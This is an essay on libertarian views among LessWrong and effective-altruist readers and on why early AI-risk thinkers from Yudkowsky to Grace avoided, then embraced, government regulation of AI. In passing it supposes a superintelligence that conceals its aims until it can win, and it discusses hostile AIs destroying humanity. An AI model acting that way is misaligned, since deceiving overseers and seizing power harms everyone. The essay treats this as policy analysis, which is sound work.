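Many LessWrong readers with libertarian attitudes lean left on economics. In 2012, 476 survey respondents reported their scores on the Political Compass, an online questionnaire that places people on two scales from −10 to 10. The average economic score was −2.4, where negative numbers mean left, and three-quarters scored −0.3 or lower. On the scale from libertarian to authoritarian, the average was −5 and three-quarters scored −4 or lower. The questionnaire's makers decide where the centre is, so the exact scores matter less than the general pattern, which is that the typical respondent favoured a good deal of personal freedom and some economic redistribution.

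The 2022 survey produced a similar mixture, even though a third of its respondents were libertarians. On scales from 1 to 5, answers averaged 2.7 on whether taxes should be lower or higher and 2.8 on the minimum wage, both just below the middle. Support for a basic income, a regular state payment to everybody, averaged 3.7, and openness to immigration averaged 4.1. The two published tallies of a question about American parties both show 36 people naming the Democrats, though they disagree about most of the other answers. Only one tally lists the Libertarian Party separately, and it shows one person naming it.

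In a smaller poll of LessWrong readers, 37 people chose a group for left-libertarians, "liberaltarians" and moderate liberals outside America. Only 11 chose the group for anarcho-capitalists, who want no state, and minarchists, who want one limited mostly to police, courts and defence. Yudkowsky calls himself a liberaltarian, which suggests his libertarianism is closer to the community's norm than More's was.

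The surveys never report moral views separately for each political label, but their totals limit how many libertarians could have leaned towards deontology. In 2023, 124 respondents were libertarians and only 29 respondents of any political label leaned towards deontology, so less than a quarter of the libertarians could have done so. The same calculation for 2012 gives at most 50 of 359, or 14%.

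Consequentialism was the most popular moral view in every survey, chosen by 62% to 64% of respondents. Most libertarians on LessWrong can therefore probably accept the consequentialist defence of the AI exception. This inference is rough, because someone can believe firmly in property rights without choosing deontology from a list of moral theories.

### Distrust of government among other readers

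Doubt about government competence extends well beyond the libertarians. Screwtape's 2023 survey included political statements written by a LessWrong user called Tailcalled, which respondents rated from 1 to 5, with 5 for strong agreement. The statement "The government knows well how to balance costs and benefits" received an average rating of 2.0 from 394 respondents, at least half of whom gave it a 1 or a 2.

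Libertarians alone can't account for this. The whole survey had only 124, so at least 70 of the people who gave a 1 or a 2 must have chosen another label or none. Even if all 124 libertarians had given the statement a 1, the other 270 people who rated it would have averaged about 2.5, below the midpoint of 3. The real average for non-libertarians was probably lower, since some libertarians presumably skipped the question or gave it a 2.

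However, the statement sets a high standard, and a firm supporter of the welfare state could also deny that governments weigh costs and benefits well. Respondents were less critical of financial regulation, giving an average rating of 2.8, close to neutral, to the statement that government rules make financial markets work well and fairly. They didn't have great faith in business either, giving an average of 3.3 to the statement that profit-seeking companies buy up firms that try to pay their workers more and then cut the wages. These ratings are evidence of a low opinion of how officials make decisions, which is close to the public-choice economists' complaint, but they are much weaker evidence of opposition to regulation in general. Without ratings from the general public, they also can't show that LessWrong readers are more distrustful than other people.

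Answers to a 2024 question suggest the same thing. Screwtape asked whether power should be more centralised or more dispersed. Of the 215 people who answered, 131 chose one of the two points on the dispersed side of the scale and 18 chose the centralised side. The survey included 71 libertarians, so at least 60 of the 131 were not libertarians. An enforced pause on AI would need a strong central authority, so many readers who do not call themselves libertarians would have to overcome a general dislike of centralised power before supporting a pause.

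LessWrong users also seem to have little trouble empathising with libertarians. In the same survey, respondents named the political identity they found hardest to empathise with. About 22% chose communists and about 22% chose reactionaries, while four of 215 chose libertarians.

### Astral Codex Ten readers and effective altruists

Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, has a much larger survey. *ACX Survey Results 2025* (2025) reports 5,975 respondents, nearly the same as the 5,981 in *ACX Survey Results 2024* (2024) but fewer than the 8,171 who answered in 2019. Every subscriber receives the survey by email, so it reaches casual readers whom a LessWrong post would miss, although they too choose whether to answer.

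Nearly 70% of respondents to one of these surveys placed themselves on the left half of a left-to-right scale. Liberal was the most common label, followed by social democratic and then libertarian. Respondents who also identified with LessWrong leaned slightly further left than the rest, and fewer of them were conservatives or neoreactionaries (members of a movement that rejects democracy). This is evidence against the idea that the core of the rationalist community is more right-wing than its wider audience. Most Astral Codex Ten readers are only loosely attached to that core. About 13% call themselves rationalists without qualification, 44% say "sorta" and another 44% say no.

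Effective altruists lean left more strongly. In the 2024 round of the regular survey run by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, 70% of respondents were on the left, 11.9% in the centre, 7.3% libertarian and 4.5% on the right. The centre and centre-left had grown since earlier rounds, while the left had shrunk. Among people who answered in both 2022 and 2024, 54 had called themselves centrists in 2022, of whom 46 still did and three had become libertarians. Three of the 292 who had been on the centre-left had also become libertarians. Very few people were becoming libertarians within the movement, though these counts exclude anyone who left between the two surveys.

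In the same year, 7.3% of effective altruists and 27.5% of LessWrong respondents chose "libertarian". That gap is too wide for sampling error to explain, but part of it comes from how the surveys asked the question. Effective altruists could choose either a position on a left-right scale or "libertarian", so a libertarian who votes for the centre-left had to pick one. LessWrong's list had no left-right scale. The two groups also overlap, since 26% of respondents to the 2024 LessWrong survey called themselves effective altruists and another 31% said "sorta".

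In a survey of philosophers, 30 of the 203 respondents who specialized in social and political philosophy (15%) leaned towards libertarianism when the alternatives were egalitarianism and communitarianism. By that measure, LessWrong has an unusually large libertarian minority, although the philosophers were considering a narrower question about what justice requires.

### Political labels and fear of AI

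None of these figures shows whether libertarians worry about AI more or less than other members of the community. That would require data on both the politics and the level of worry of each respondent. RobertM's impression that libertarian advocates of AI regulation are unusually pessimistic concerned a small group, and a survey of readers would be a different test.

The best published clue to how many libertarians in the community put AI first comes from 2012, when Alexander asked LessWrong readers which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100. An engineered pandemic came first with 272 votes, followed by environmental collapse with 171 and AI with 160, or 13.5% of respondents. Since the survey had 359 libertarians, at least 199 of them, more than half, did not put AI first. The true number was almost certainly higher, because it is very unlikely that everyone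 who chose AI was a libertarian. Alexander published the raw answers, so the exact overlap can easily be calculated. But the survey was taken ten years before ChatGPT, when most LessWrong readers thought another disaster was more likely.

Later surveys have a question about catastrophe that doesn't separate AI from other causes. In 2024 the median respondent put the chance of a disaster killing more than 90% of humanity before 2100 at 30%. The 2022 and 2023 figures are hard to use because the question's heading referred to the probability of a catastrophe, but its text was about the probability of reaching 2100 without one. Some respondents may have answered one version and some the other. The published results for 2022 to 2024 contain no question about whether governments should limit AI.

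Astral Codex Ten's survey data are the most promising source for comparing readers' political labels with their concern about AI, though nobody seems to have published that comparison. About 5,500 of the 2025 respondents agreed to let Alexander publish their answers, and anyone can download them. He left out or grouped some answers to protect respondents' anonymity. If the political labels are among them, a researcher would have to ask him for the fuller file, which he says he will probably send to people who explain why they want it.

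If a fifth of the 5,500 people in the sample were libertarians, about 1,100 people, a researcher could reliably detect a gap of three or four percentage points between the share of libertarians who are worried about AI and the share of other people who are. In the 2024 LessWrong survey, which had 71 libertarians, the gap would have to be about 14 points. The researcher should also compare people of similar age and occupation, because a programmer may be both more libertarian and more aware of AI than a teacher, without either trait causing the other.

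Even a clear result could mislead, because some people find these blogs through an interest in AI and others because they like free-market economics. A libertarian reader may have come for the economics and have no special interest in AI, while a socialist reader probably came for some other reason, and AI is a likely one. Libertarian readers could then appear less worried about AI than socialist readers even if politics and fear of AI were unrelated in the wider population. This is Berkson's bias again, but in the opposite direction from its effect on RobertM's advocates.

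Fear of AI alone does not show that someone is "libertarian except for AI". To count the people who hold that stance, a survey would have to ask whether respondents oppose most regulation and whether they want strong state limits on AI, then report how many said yes to both. Two extra questions would be enough, but organisers are under pressure to keep surveys short. *2025 unofficial lw community census request for comments* (2025) set aside seven questions for politics. When a reader complained that the finished survey had nothing about people's use of AI chatbots, Screwtape replied that he had cut those questions to make it shorter.

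## Why early AI-risk thinkers did not turn to government

Between about 2000 and 2015, the people who worried most about superintelligence seldom asked governments to restrain it. Their libertarianism explains part of this, but several of their reasons did not depend on it. They thought nobody could enforce a ban everywhere and a political campaign would probably take too long. They also hoped a small group could solve the problem without anyone's permission.

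### Bill Joy's call to give up dangerous research

In April 2000 Wired published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay by Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would put mass destruction within reach of small groups, and that intelligent machines might eventually replace people. A forecast by Hans Moravec, a roboticist the Extropians admired, had alarmed him. Joy proposed "relinquishment", or giving up the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge because of what people could do with them.

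Max More replied for the Extropians in "Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future" that relinquishment would not work, and that it would be wrong even if it did, because people were dying of diseases that the new technologies might cure. He described ageing as an extinction already under way, one person at a time.

The moral half of More's reply rests more on transhumanist hopes than on libertarian principles, since someone who wanted the state to pay for life extension could make the same argument. Its strength depends on how much a pause would reduce the risk from AI. About 0.7% of the world's population dies each year, so a participant in a 2024 LessWrong debate reasoned that if AI would abolish death as soon as it arrived, a one-year pause would result in the deaths of 0.7% of people. The pause would then be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.7 percentage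 points. This calculation considers only people already alive, so anyone who also cares about future generations should accept the pause for a smaller cut in the risk.

### Strategies that need everyone to cooperate

Yudkowsky also thought relinquishment was unworkable, and he explained why in "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk", a chapter in an Oxford University Press book on global catastrophes. Yudkowsky (2008) classified ways of reducing a risk by how many people have to cooperate. A local strategy needs only a group with enough talent and money to finish a particular task. A majoritarian strategy needs most of some large body, such as a legislature or the world's countries, to cooperate. A unanimous strategy needs everybody, so a single defector can ruin it.

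He then applied this classification to technology. Speeding up a desirable technology is a local strategy, and slowing down a dangerous one is a difficult majoritarian strategy. Halting one, as Joy called for, usually requires "an impossible unanimous strategy".

Yudkowsky did not dismiss regulation. He suggested that a law could require researchers to publish their plans for making an AI "Friendly", his word for an AI with benevolent goals, or punish researchers whose AIs cause damage. He thought this might be enough if a majority of Friendly AIs could protect humanity from a hostile minority and the first AI could not cause a global catastrophe by itself. Laws against ordinary crime work under similar conditions, because the few people who break them don't destroy everyone else.

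He doubted that AI would meet those conditions. He called sharp jumps in intelligence the "dominant probability", though he refused to give a narrow confidence interval. After such a jump, one AI might be too powerful for any majority to resist. He thought no legislature could change whether a single defector can cause a global catastrophe, because that is a fact of nature.

He illustrated the worst case with a pack of cards. In this case, one hostile AI can destroy humanity whatever the Friendly ones do, and no AI can stop researchers from building more. Each new AI is like a card turned over from the deck, and eventually one will be the ace of clubs, which stands for the hostile AI. If each new AI had a 2% chance of being fatal, humanity's chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98^35, or about 49%. A law that cut the rate of new AIs to a tenth would make the danger build up ten times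 more slowly, but would not remove it.

Yudkowsky also had practical objections to political campaigns. He argued that movements can take decades to win, and that history books make success look common because they leave out most failed movements. He thought raising a hundred million dollars was far easier than changing global politics. He advised anyone unwilling to give their whole life to a majoritarian strategy not to bother, and warned that one life would not be enough. None of these objections depends on a libertarian view of the state.

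Other writers reached similar conclusions without wanting a smaller government. *Regulation and AI Risk*, a LessWrong wiki page by Kaj_Sotala, Niremetal and John_Maxwell, summarises the early literature on regulating artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. McGinnis argued in 2010 that researchers could work on AGI in a garage, whereas nuclear weapons need large, visible infrastructure. He wanted governments to fund safe AGI research instead of regulating it. Kaushal and Nolan warned in 2015 that regulation would give a speed advantage to any project willing to evade it. They also suggested state funding, possibly on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

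The same literature included proposals to regulate. Yampolskiy and Fox suggested in 2012 that boards should review AGI research, as university boards already review medical experiments. Scherer argued in 2015 that regulation might work because large companies and government bodies were doing a growing share of the research. His point weakens the garage argument, since inspectors can find a large company more easily than a hobbyist. Yudkowsky's 2026 proposal to confine AI chips to supervised datacentres relies on a similar advantage. Some people still believe the garage argument. In a 2025 discussion on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, one participant argued that superintelligence needs ideas and not much computing power, so someone will eventually build it despite any efforts to delay it.

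### Doubts that officials would understand the problem

In the opening of his chapter, which he had drafted by August 2006, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it". He was warning everyone who discusses AI, not politicians in particular, but the problem also affects regulators, because a licensing agency needs some way to tell a safe design from a dangerous one. He described an easy scenario in which human institutions could reliably tell Friendly AIs from unfriendly ones and hand over power that they could later take back, but he did not plan for it.

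This objection concerns the state of the science more than the quality of officials, and it would have applied even to a brilliant and honest agency. A drug regulator can compare patients who took a medicine with patients who did not, but nobody in 2008 knew how to run an equivalent trial on a machine smarter than its testers.

Yudkowsky makes a more familiar complaint about regulators when the chapter discusses raising human intelligence, which he had considered working on instead of AI. He feared that agencies would not approve the human experiments. He saw them as blocking useful research, much as the Extropians and the George Mason economists saw the FDA. The same view could have led him to expect an AI agency to be too strict, though in the case of AI that strictness might have been useful.

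Pessimism about institutions extended well beyond governments. MIRI (2014) published an edited transcript of an October 2013 strategy discussion between Yudkowsky, MIRI's executive director Luke Muehlhauser, and three other people from effective altruism. The three were Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, and two Stanford researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky says that civilisation is not handling the problem. Muehlhauser gives as one reason for doing technical work that "we need to start making technical progress since no one else will". His complaint covers universities and companies as well as governments. None of the five worked in government or had a job that required knowing what a government could do.

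Goertzel and Pitt, whom Kaj_Sotala and colleagues also cite, worried in 2012 about a different problem: governments might act only after a "Sputnik moment", a technical achievement that made AGI obviously possible, as the Soviet satellite of 1957 had done for space travel. Researchers might then need little time to build AGI, while countries would need much longer to negotiate a treaty, so officials could understand the problem well and still act too late.

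### Arms races and publicity

A country that thinks its rivals are building a superintelligence may hurry to build one first. McGinnis opposed regulation partly for this reason, since a rule in one country could not bind the others. Shulman and Armstrong, however, suggested in 2009 that AGI would be so destabilising that world leaders might cooperate more than usual. Gubrud had argued in 1997 that nanotechnology could make countries more self-reliant and therefore less cooperative, and that AGI might contribute to this. Neither side had much evidence, because no comparable technology existed.

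Publicity raises a related problem, because warning people that a machine could take over the world also tells them that such a machine would be powerful, and generals might pay more attention to the second part. The best-known example of someone taking up the idea involves a private company. In 2025 Wei Dai, who had written to the Extropians' list, cited an article according to which Shane Legg first heard of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000 and went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind in 2010, after Yudkowsky had introduced the founders to Peter Thiel. The example shows that talking about AGI can recruit people to build it, but not that warnings do, because Yudkowsky in 2000 still wanted to bring superintelligence about quickly.

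MIRI spoke publicly about AI risk despite fears about publicity. Its 2013 mission statement, which Muehlhauser quotes in MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), lists raising awareness among its tasks. One participant in the 2025 discussion thought this publicity had probably brought superintelligence closer, but also thought that people whose lives are at risk should by default be told. The case for keeping governments uninformed has since become much weaker. A commenter in the 2024 LessWrong debate observed that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had already made official attention unavoidable.

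### The plan to build a safe AI first

Well before he wrote his chapter, Yudkowsky set out in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) the design features he thought would produce a benevolent AI. The chapter explained why building one might make a worldwide agreement unnecessary. The outcome for humanity might depend mainly on whichever mind first crosses some threshold, such as the ability to keep improving itself. In that case, a hostile first mind could wipe people out, but a Friendly one could prevent hostile ones from appearing or find another way to protect people. Somebody would then need to succeed only once, in one place, without everyone's cooperation.

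Yudkowsky admitted that this was an extremely difficult technical challenge, because the builders would have to succeed on their first attempt and before anyone with lower standards did. He defended the plan partly because the preparation would still be useful if intelligence grew slowly, since researchers could switch to making most AIs Friendly. He argued that a strategy designed for slow growth would fail catastrophically if intelligence jumped suddenly.

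People at MIRI disagreed about who should build Friendly AI. Muehlhauser wrote in a 2013 post for MIRI that Yudkowsky usually spoke of MIRI itself, or "a functional equivalent", creating it, and that he himself was less confident that MIRI should try. They compromised on a mission statement that put research and public awareness first, with building Friendly AI to follow if necessary.

Wei Dai had opposed the plan since 2004, when he suggested that the institute might do more good by publicising the dangers of unsafe AI and studying how to raise human intelligence. His *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) argues that the plan was bad even given what people knew at the time, because a small team working fast and in secret cannot find its own mistakes. Cryptographers publish their security proofs so that the whole profession can attack them, and flaws still turn up years later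 in systems that people had thought provably secure. MIRI's problem was harder because it included unsolved philosophical questions about what an AI ought to value. Dai had asked Yudkowsky how anybody would catch his errors if he was the only philosopher on the team.

Dai's critics made some good points. One said that nobody should build AGI, but that if somebody was going to anyway, a group that knew how to make it safe might be right to go first. Dai answered that he could not recall MIRI saying in those years that nobody should build it, and that people tend to think of themselves as careful and others as reckless. Another participant doubted that MIRI's plan had sped up the race, since DeepMind's founders probably expected MIRI to fail. Dai also believed the plan had made it harder for people calling for a pause to attract attention and money. He gave no evidence for this when asked in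 that exchange, so it remains a plausible guess.

The plan relied on private donors and needed nothing from the state, which suited libertarians, but it put off the question of who should decide for everybody. The AI that Yudkowsky hoped for would have been able to stop anyone on Earth from building a rival, which is more power than any government has. Some LessWrong readers noticed this. One pointed out that a Friendly AI would probably reduce the income and status of every working politician, and that an AI built to serve everyone's values would need some way of counting and weighting them, much like a vote.

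### What "Politics is the Mind-Killer" says

Yudkowsky published the short essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer* on 18 February 2007. Its title became a slogan on LessWrong, and people sometimes blame it for the community's lack of interest in policy. Yudkowsky argues that people evolved in small groups where losing a political argument could get them killed, so they still treat arguments as soldiers, feeling obliged to support every one on their own side and attack every one on the other. Someone who weighs evidence fairly at work may stop doing so once a question becomes partisan.

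His advice is mostly about teaching. He tells writers to avoid examples from current politics when making a point about science or reasoning, and to use Louis XVI and the French Revolution when the point itself is political. He complains about a standard logic puzzle in AI textbooks that asks whether Richard Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist. He thinks the puzzle distracts students and may make Republicans feel unwelcome in the field.

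Yudkowsky's essay "Politics Is the Mind-Killer" does not discuss AI risk, the competence of governments or the merits of regulation. In it he writes, "I'm not saying that I think we should be apolitical", and calls politics an important domain in which individuals should apply their rationality. He wrote about regulation a month later, in "Blue or Green on Regulation?"

Some readers took a stronger lesson from the slogan "politics is the mind-killer". Gene Healy quoted the essay in a Washington Examiner column to argue that politics makes people worse and that party loyalty serves politicians. The LessWrong post *EY "Politics is the Mind Killer" sighting at Washington Examiner and Reason.com* notes that the column also appeared on the site of *Reason*, a libertarian magazine. One LessWrong user credited the community with making him realise that politics was "mostly bunk". Another read the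 slogan as a warning only about party loyalties, and said that people discussed political principles on LessWrong all the time.

The slogan may have discouraged people from learning how laws get made, but nobody has measured that effect. The warning itself is not libertarian, since a social democrat can agree that party loyalty damages reasoning and still want a strong regulator.

### How much depended on libertarian views

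An early AI-risk thinker who believed that their own government was honest and competent would still have had to explain how it could stop research in other countries, how it would recognise a safe design and whether it could act in time. More's objection to relinquishment would also still have applied if they shared his hopes for medicine. Trusting the government would mainly have removed the expectation that officials block useful research, along with any belief that state coercion is wrong in itself.

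Libertarian views probably had more influence on which difficulties people chose to tackle. Yudkowsky thought a worldwide halt was impossible and a Friendly AI extremely hard to build, and he gave up on the halt but spent years on the AI. His argument about cooperation partly justifies this, since one determined group can work on a technical problem alone. But someone who liked governments might have worked equally hard on treaties, inspections and ways of detecting secret projects. The founders of the World Transhumanist Association had already treated disasters as a matter for public policy. Even Dai, who proposed trying to delay all significant AI work until a generation of cloned or genetically selected geniuses had grown up, wanted the time for better research.

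### The criticism that they expected too little regulation

In November 2023, soon after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, the researcher Matthew Barnett published a post on the social response to AI risk. He argued that people who write about AI disasters often assume society will ignore the danger until too late, and that this assumption already looked false. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum agreed and offered four explanations:

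- Rationalists in the San Francisco Bay Area were mostly technology-loving libertarians who expected governments to do nothing useful.
- Readers had taken too much from "Politics is the Mind-Killer".
- Many people expected AI to improve so suddenly that no warning would reach the public.
- The community treated AI risk as a technical problem and undervalued work on government.

The commenter admitted that the first of these was an overly broad stereotype, and libertarians are indeed a minority in the LessWrong surveys. Another participant defended the 2007 essay as "pretty measured". The commenter conceded that the evidence was personal experience and intuition, and said the problem was that people had stretched the essay into a norm of ignoring politics altogether.

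Barnett raised a better objection to the libertarian explanation. He said he broadly shared the community's background biases, which had led him to expect governments to regulate any frightening new technology by default, though not always thoughtfully. He quoted Yudkowsky on the historical record of excessive caution. Someone who believes officials overregulate medicines and nuclear power should expect them to overregulate AI too.

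The two positions are consistent if AI gives no warning. The public-choice explanation for overcautious drug regulators is that visible victims put pressure on officials. A superintelligence that concealed its aims until it could win would produce no victims beforehand, so officials would feel no pressure to act. The forecast of little regulation depends more on the expected speed of AI progress than on anyone's politics. The commenter agreed that the forecast relied heavily on the assumption of a sudden jump, and expected smaller accidents to alert governments first.

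Events have supported Barnett's view that governments would notice, but less clearly his view of how far they would go. California, for example, adopted the disclosure duties of SB 53 but not the stricter SB 1047. The early thinkers' forecast also depended partly on their own actions, since many of them later campaigned for the regulation they had not expected.

### A field that began in Washington

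In a 2024 LessWrong debate under a post opposing AI regulation, a user called Orpheus16 wrote that cultural pressure against policy advocacy had been very strong. Orpheus16 imagined that if the field had attracted national-security officials instead of "Bay Area libertarians", people would have assumed that the government should decide, while still thinking hard about how companies and markets might contribute. People in that world would have seen anyone who wanted to tell venture capitalists about AI as reckless. Orpheus16 argued that a person can be wary of government and still want more regulation than existed at the time, and mentioned licensing, reporting duties and emergency planning as options well short of a pause.

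A critic thought that advocates of regulation had not considered regulatory capture, the process by which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates. Orpheus16 replied that nearly all the policy people they regularly talked to had considered ways regulation could backfire. The critic accepted this but wanted to see papers, or at least blog posts. Another advocate said he had raised capture repeatedly in private conversations with the critic, and had even called it the most likely outcome. This supports both sides, because the advocates had worried about capture but had published little on it.

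The critic's larger objection was that strict regulation could cause an existential catastrophe, either because it might lead to a totalitarian state or because governments might be worse than companies at alignment. On that view, people who put p(doom) at 10% were no longer natural allies of people who put it above 80%. Orpheus16 thought people should ally with others who wanted the same policies, even if they disagreed about the risk.

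The field's membership was partly an accident, though it is less clear that a field made up of defence ministry officials would have been safer. They would have known much more about treaties and inspections than the Extropians did, but they would also have been more likely to ask how soon their own country could have a superintelligence.

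## How support for regulation grew after 2015

After 2015, several of the early thinkers' reasons for leaving government out weakened. Rival companies took up the plan to build a safe AI first, MIRI lost confidence in its own research, and ChatGPT made officials pay attention to AI whether or not anyone warned them. As a result, some people who distrusted the state came to support strong limits on AI, though many others who now call for limits never shared that distrust.

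### Laboratories that worried people helped to start

In December 2015 Elon Musk, Sam Altman and several researchers founded OpenAI, which began as a non-profit. Musk and Altman feared that a single company or villain might become the sole owner of a superintelligence, and they wanted to spread the technology widely so that others could resist. Scott Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that they were arguing over who would use a superintelligence when nobody knew how to make one obey anybody. If Dr. Evil did manage to use one, Alexander wrote, the right response would be to "cry tears of joy and declare victory".

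In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million. In 2021 some of OpenAI's safety researchers left to found Anthropic, which they presented as even more careful than OpenAI. Alexander noted on his blog that Anthropic had raised $580 million, mostly from rationalists and effective altruists who believed its promises about safety.

Yudkowsky's original plan needed one careful team that could take its time. Now DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all employed people who worried about AI, and each company had a reason to hurry in case the others were less careful. A commenter responding to Akash, in *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, concluded that "the AI Safety community has created the AGI race." This overstates the community's role, because Google, Facebook and Chinese companies had commercial reasons to build AI anyway. But the private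 efforts of people worried about AI had failed to prevent a race. One reader on Astral Codex Ten argued instead that nobody else would stop if OpenAI did, so at least one company that cared about alignment should keep going.

The companies' growth also weakened the garage argument. Alexander estimated that training a model at the level of GPT-5 would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which no hobbyist could pay.

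### MIRI's loss of confidence in its research

At the end of 2020 MIRI reported limited progress on the research it had started in 2017 and said its research leaders were looking for more promising paths. By April 2022 Yudkowsky had become much more pessimistic and expected humanity to fail to solve alignment in time. He announced a "Death With Dignity" strategy for MIRI on April Fools' Day, but his pessimism was sincere.

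He did not yet call for a law. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) quotes two of his posts from that year. In one he predicted that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's researchers would destroy the world perhaps a year later. In the other he wrote that two years after the first company could destroy the world, five more would be able to, because suitable chips were everywhere and knowledge kept spreading. He thought restraint would only postpone the disaster unless progress in both hardware and software stopped completely worldwide.

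He had reasoned the same way in his 2008 chapter, but by 2022 he no longer had a technical plan he believed in as the alternative.

### Alexander on whether to fight the AI companies

In August 2022 Alexander published *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, an essay on why people who feared AI were on such good terms with the companies building it. He began by imagining a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace went to the same parties (also in Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022). Some people in AI safety thought they should act more like environmental activists and press for regulation. They didn't have to trust the government to regulate wisely, because burdensome rules would also slow the industry. Alexander pointed out that the European Union's ban on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power had effectively stopped those industries.

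He then gave the arguments he had heard against this strategy. A campaign to shame AI companies would mostly hurt those capable of shame, which at the time were DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It would also forfeit the benefits of being on good terms with them. The archive's page on *Demis Hassabis*, the head of DeepMind, includes Alexander's remark that Hassabis sometimes said he might slow the company down as it approached superintelligence. Friendly companies might also agree on a policy for publishing dangerous results, or help to draft rules. Alexander called the latter "company-approved regulatory capture" but still counted it as an advantage.

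China was the biggest problem, because American regulations don't bind Chinese companies. Alexander asked whether people would prefer OpenAI to get superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. When he told AI policy specialists that an agreement with China sounded extremely hard, they asked whether it was harder than solving alignment, and he conceded the point.

Readers took the essay as a case against slowing AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 268*, in March 2023, Alexander asked them to stop citing him in support of that view. He had only wanted to move people beyond repeating that somebody should slow AI down, and he wrote, "I'm not against it". His remaining reservation was about the risks of going without AI, not distrust of regulators. In October 2023 he put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but thought that without AI there was at least a 50%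 chance of humanity dying out or sliding into severe decline within a century, through engineered diseases or failing institutions. He therefore favoured short, carefully designed pauses over a permanent ban.

He later answered part of the objection about China. According to Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, he argued that the United States had about ten times China's computing power, while safety rules would add at most 1% or 2% to the cost of training a model. He thought chip export controls mattered far more. This is a good defence of testing and reporting duties, but it doesn't answer the objection to a one-sided pause, which would cost a company far more than 2%.

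### Grace's case for trying to slow AI

Grace, a researcher at the AI Impacts project, published her essay four months after Alexander's. She complained that people had spent about fifteen years trying to design a godlike AI that would save the world, then dismissed coordination between governments as too ambitious. She thought slowing at least some AI research was probably worth trying, though she had no strong view on any particular measure.

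Grace answered the claim that nobody can stop a valuable technology by listing technologies that people had slowed for reasons of safety or ethics, including nuclear power, human cloning and medical research. She wrote that from the 1970s to the 2000s the FDA banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Libertarians tell stories like this to show the harm regulators do, but Grace used them as evidence that regulators can slow a technology. The list is weaker evidence about a worldwide halt, because most of these technologies offered governments less military advantage than advanced AI might, and the nuclear powers went on building weapons long after they understood the danger.

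Others had told Grace that regulators wouldn't understand AI well enough to write good rules. She replied that merely slowing an activity down takes little understanding, since ignorant regulators do it every day without meaning to. The best objection came from a commenter under *We can prevent progress conceptual clarity and inspiration*, who argued that slowing AI helps only if the rules slow safety research less, and suspected that American red tape would slow it more. Grace's reply works best for someone who expects little from safety research at its present pace, as Yudkowsky did by 2022.

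She also rejected the idea that asking for regulation would betray friends at the AI companies. She argued that researchers have no moral right to endanger everyone, and that many of them shared her fears. In a survey, the median machine-learning researcher put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 5% to 10%. She thought even a delay of a year or two would be valuable, because public opinion and relations between countries can change quickly.

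### Whether AI development is an arms race

Grace's most careful argument addressed the fear that if one side slows down, a less careful rival will win. She described a game in which two players each choose whether to build a powerful AI. A player who builds gives up one unit. If only one player builds and humanity survives, the builder takes the other's ten units. If either player builds, there is a 50% chance that both lose everything, which is ten units each. The table shows the average result for you.

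| | Rival builds | Rival refrains |
|---|---|---|
| You build | −6 | −1 |
| You refrain | −10 | 0 |

Your best move is to do what your rival does. If your rival builds, building too limits your losses, but if your rival refrains, building alone makes you worse off. In an ordinary arms race, by contrast, building is the better choice whatever the other side does.

If the chance of disaster is p, building alone brings an average of 9 − 20p units, so it is worthwhile only when p is below 45%. If a rival is already building, joining in is worthwhile until p reaches 90%. Between 45% and 90%, each side will hold back if it trusts the other to hold back too.

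Grace admitted that she had made the numbers up, and that extinction is far worse than losing ten units. If it counted as a loss of 100 units, building alone would stop being worthwhile once the chance of disaster passed about 8%. The 90% figure would stay the same, because a rival who builds has already exposed everyone to the danger. Her game therefore supports a mutual agreement much more strongly than a halt by one country. It also assumes that both players estimate the danger correctly, but the people who run AI companies may think it much smaller than their critics do.

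She then built a more complicated model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed, and some of its safety work helps the other side. In one example, unaligned AI had only a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival put all its effort into speed. The best choice was still to put all of one's own effort into safety, because half of that work made the rival's AI safer too. Grace thought these models too crude to settle the matter but better than the vague intuition that people must race.

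### ChatGPT, the pause letter and the TIME article

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, about three weeks before Grace's essay. Within months it had drawn so much attention and investment that keeping quiet about AI no longer protected anyone. ChatGPT also made the AI race worse. The commenter who blamed the safety community for the race mentioned a Peking University professor who had just told a Communist Party conference that China must go all in to reach AGI before the United States.

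In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk, published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The signatories, who included Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly.

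Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. A week later he published his article in TIME, calling for an indefinite worldwide shutdown that governments would enforce by military action if necessary. He still believed, as in 2008, that everyone had to take part, but he now thought that asking governments for something very unlikely was better than relying on technical work he expected to fail. The article was a turning point because the best-known advocate of building a safe AI first had publicly abandoned that plan and was addressing ordinary readers and politicians instead of the LessWrong community.

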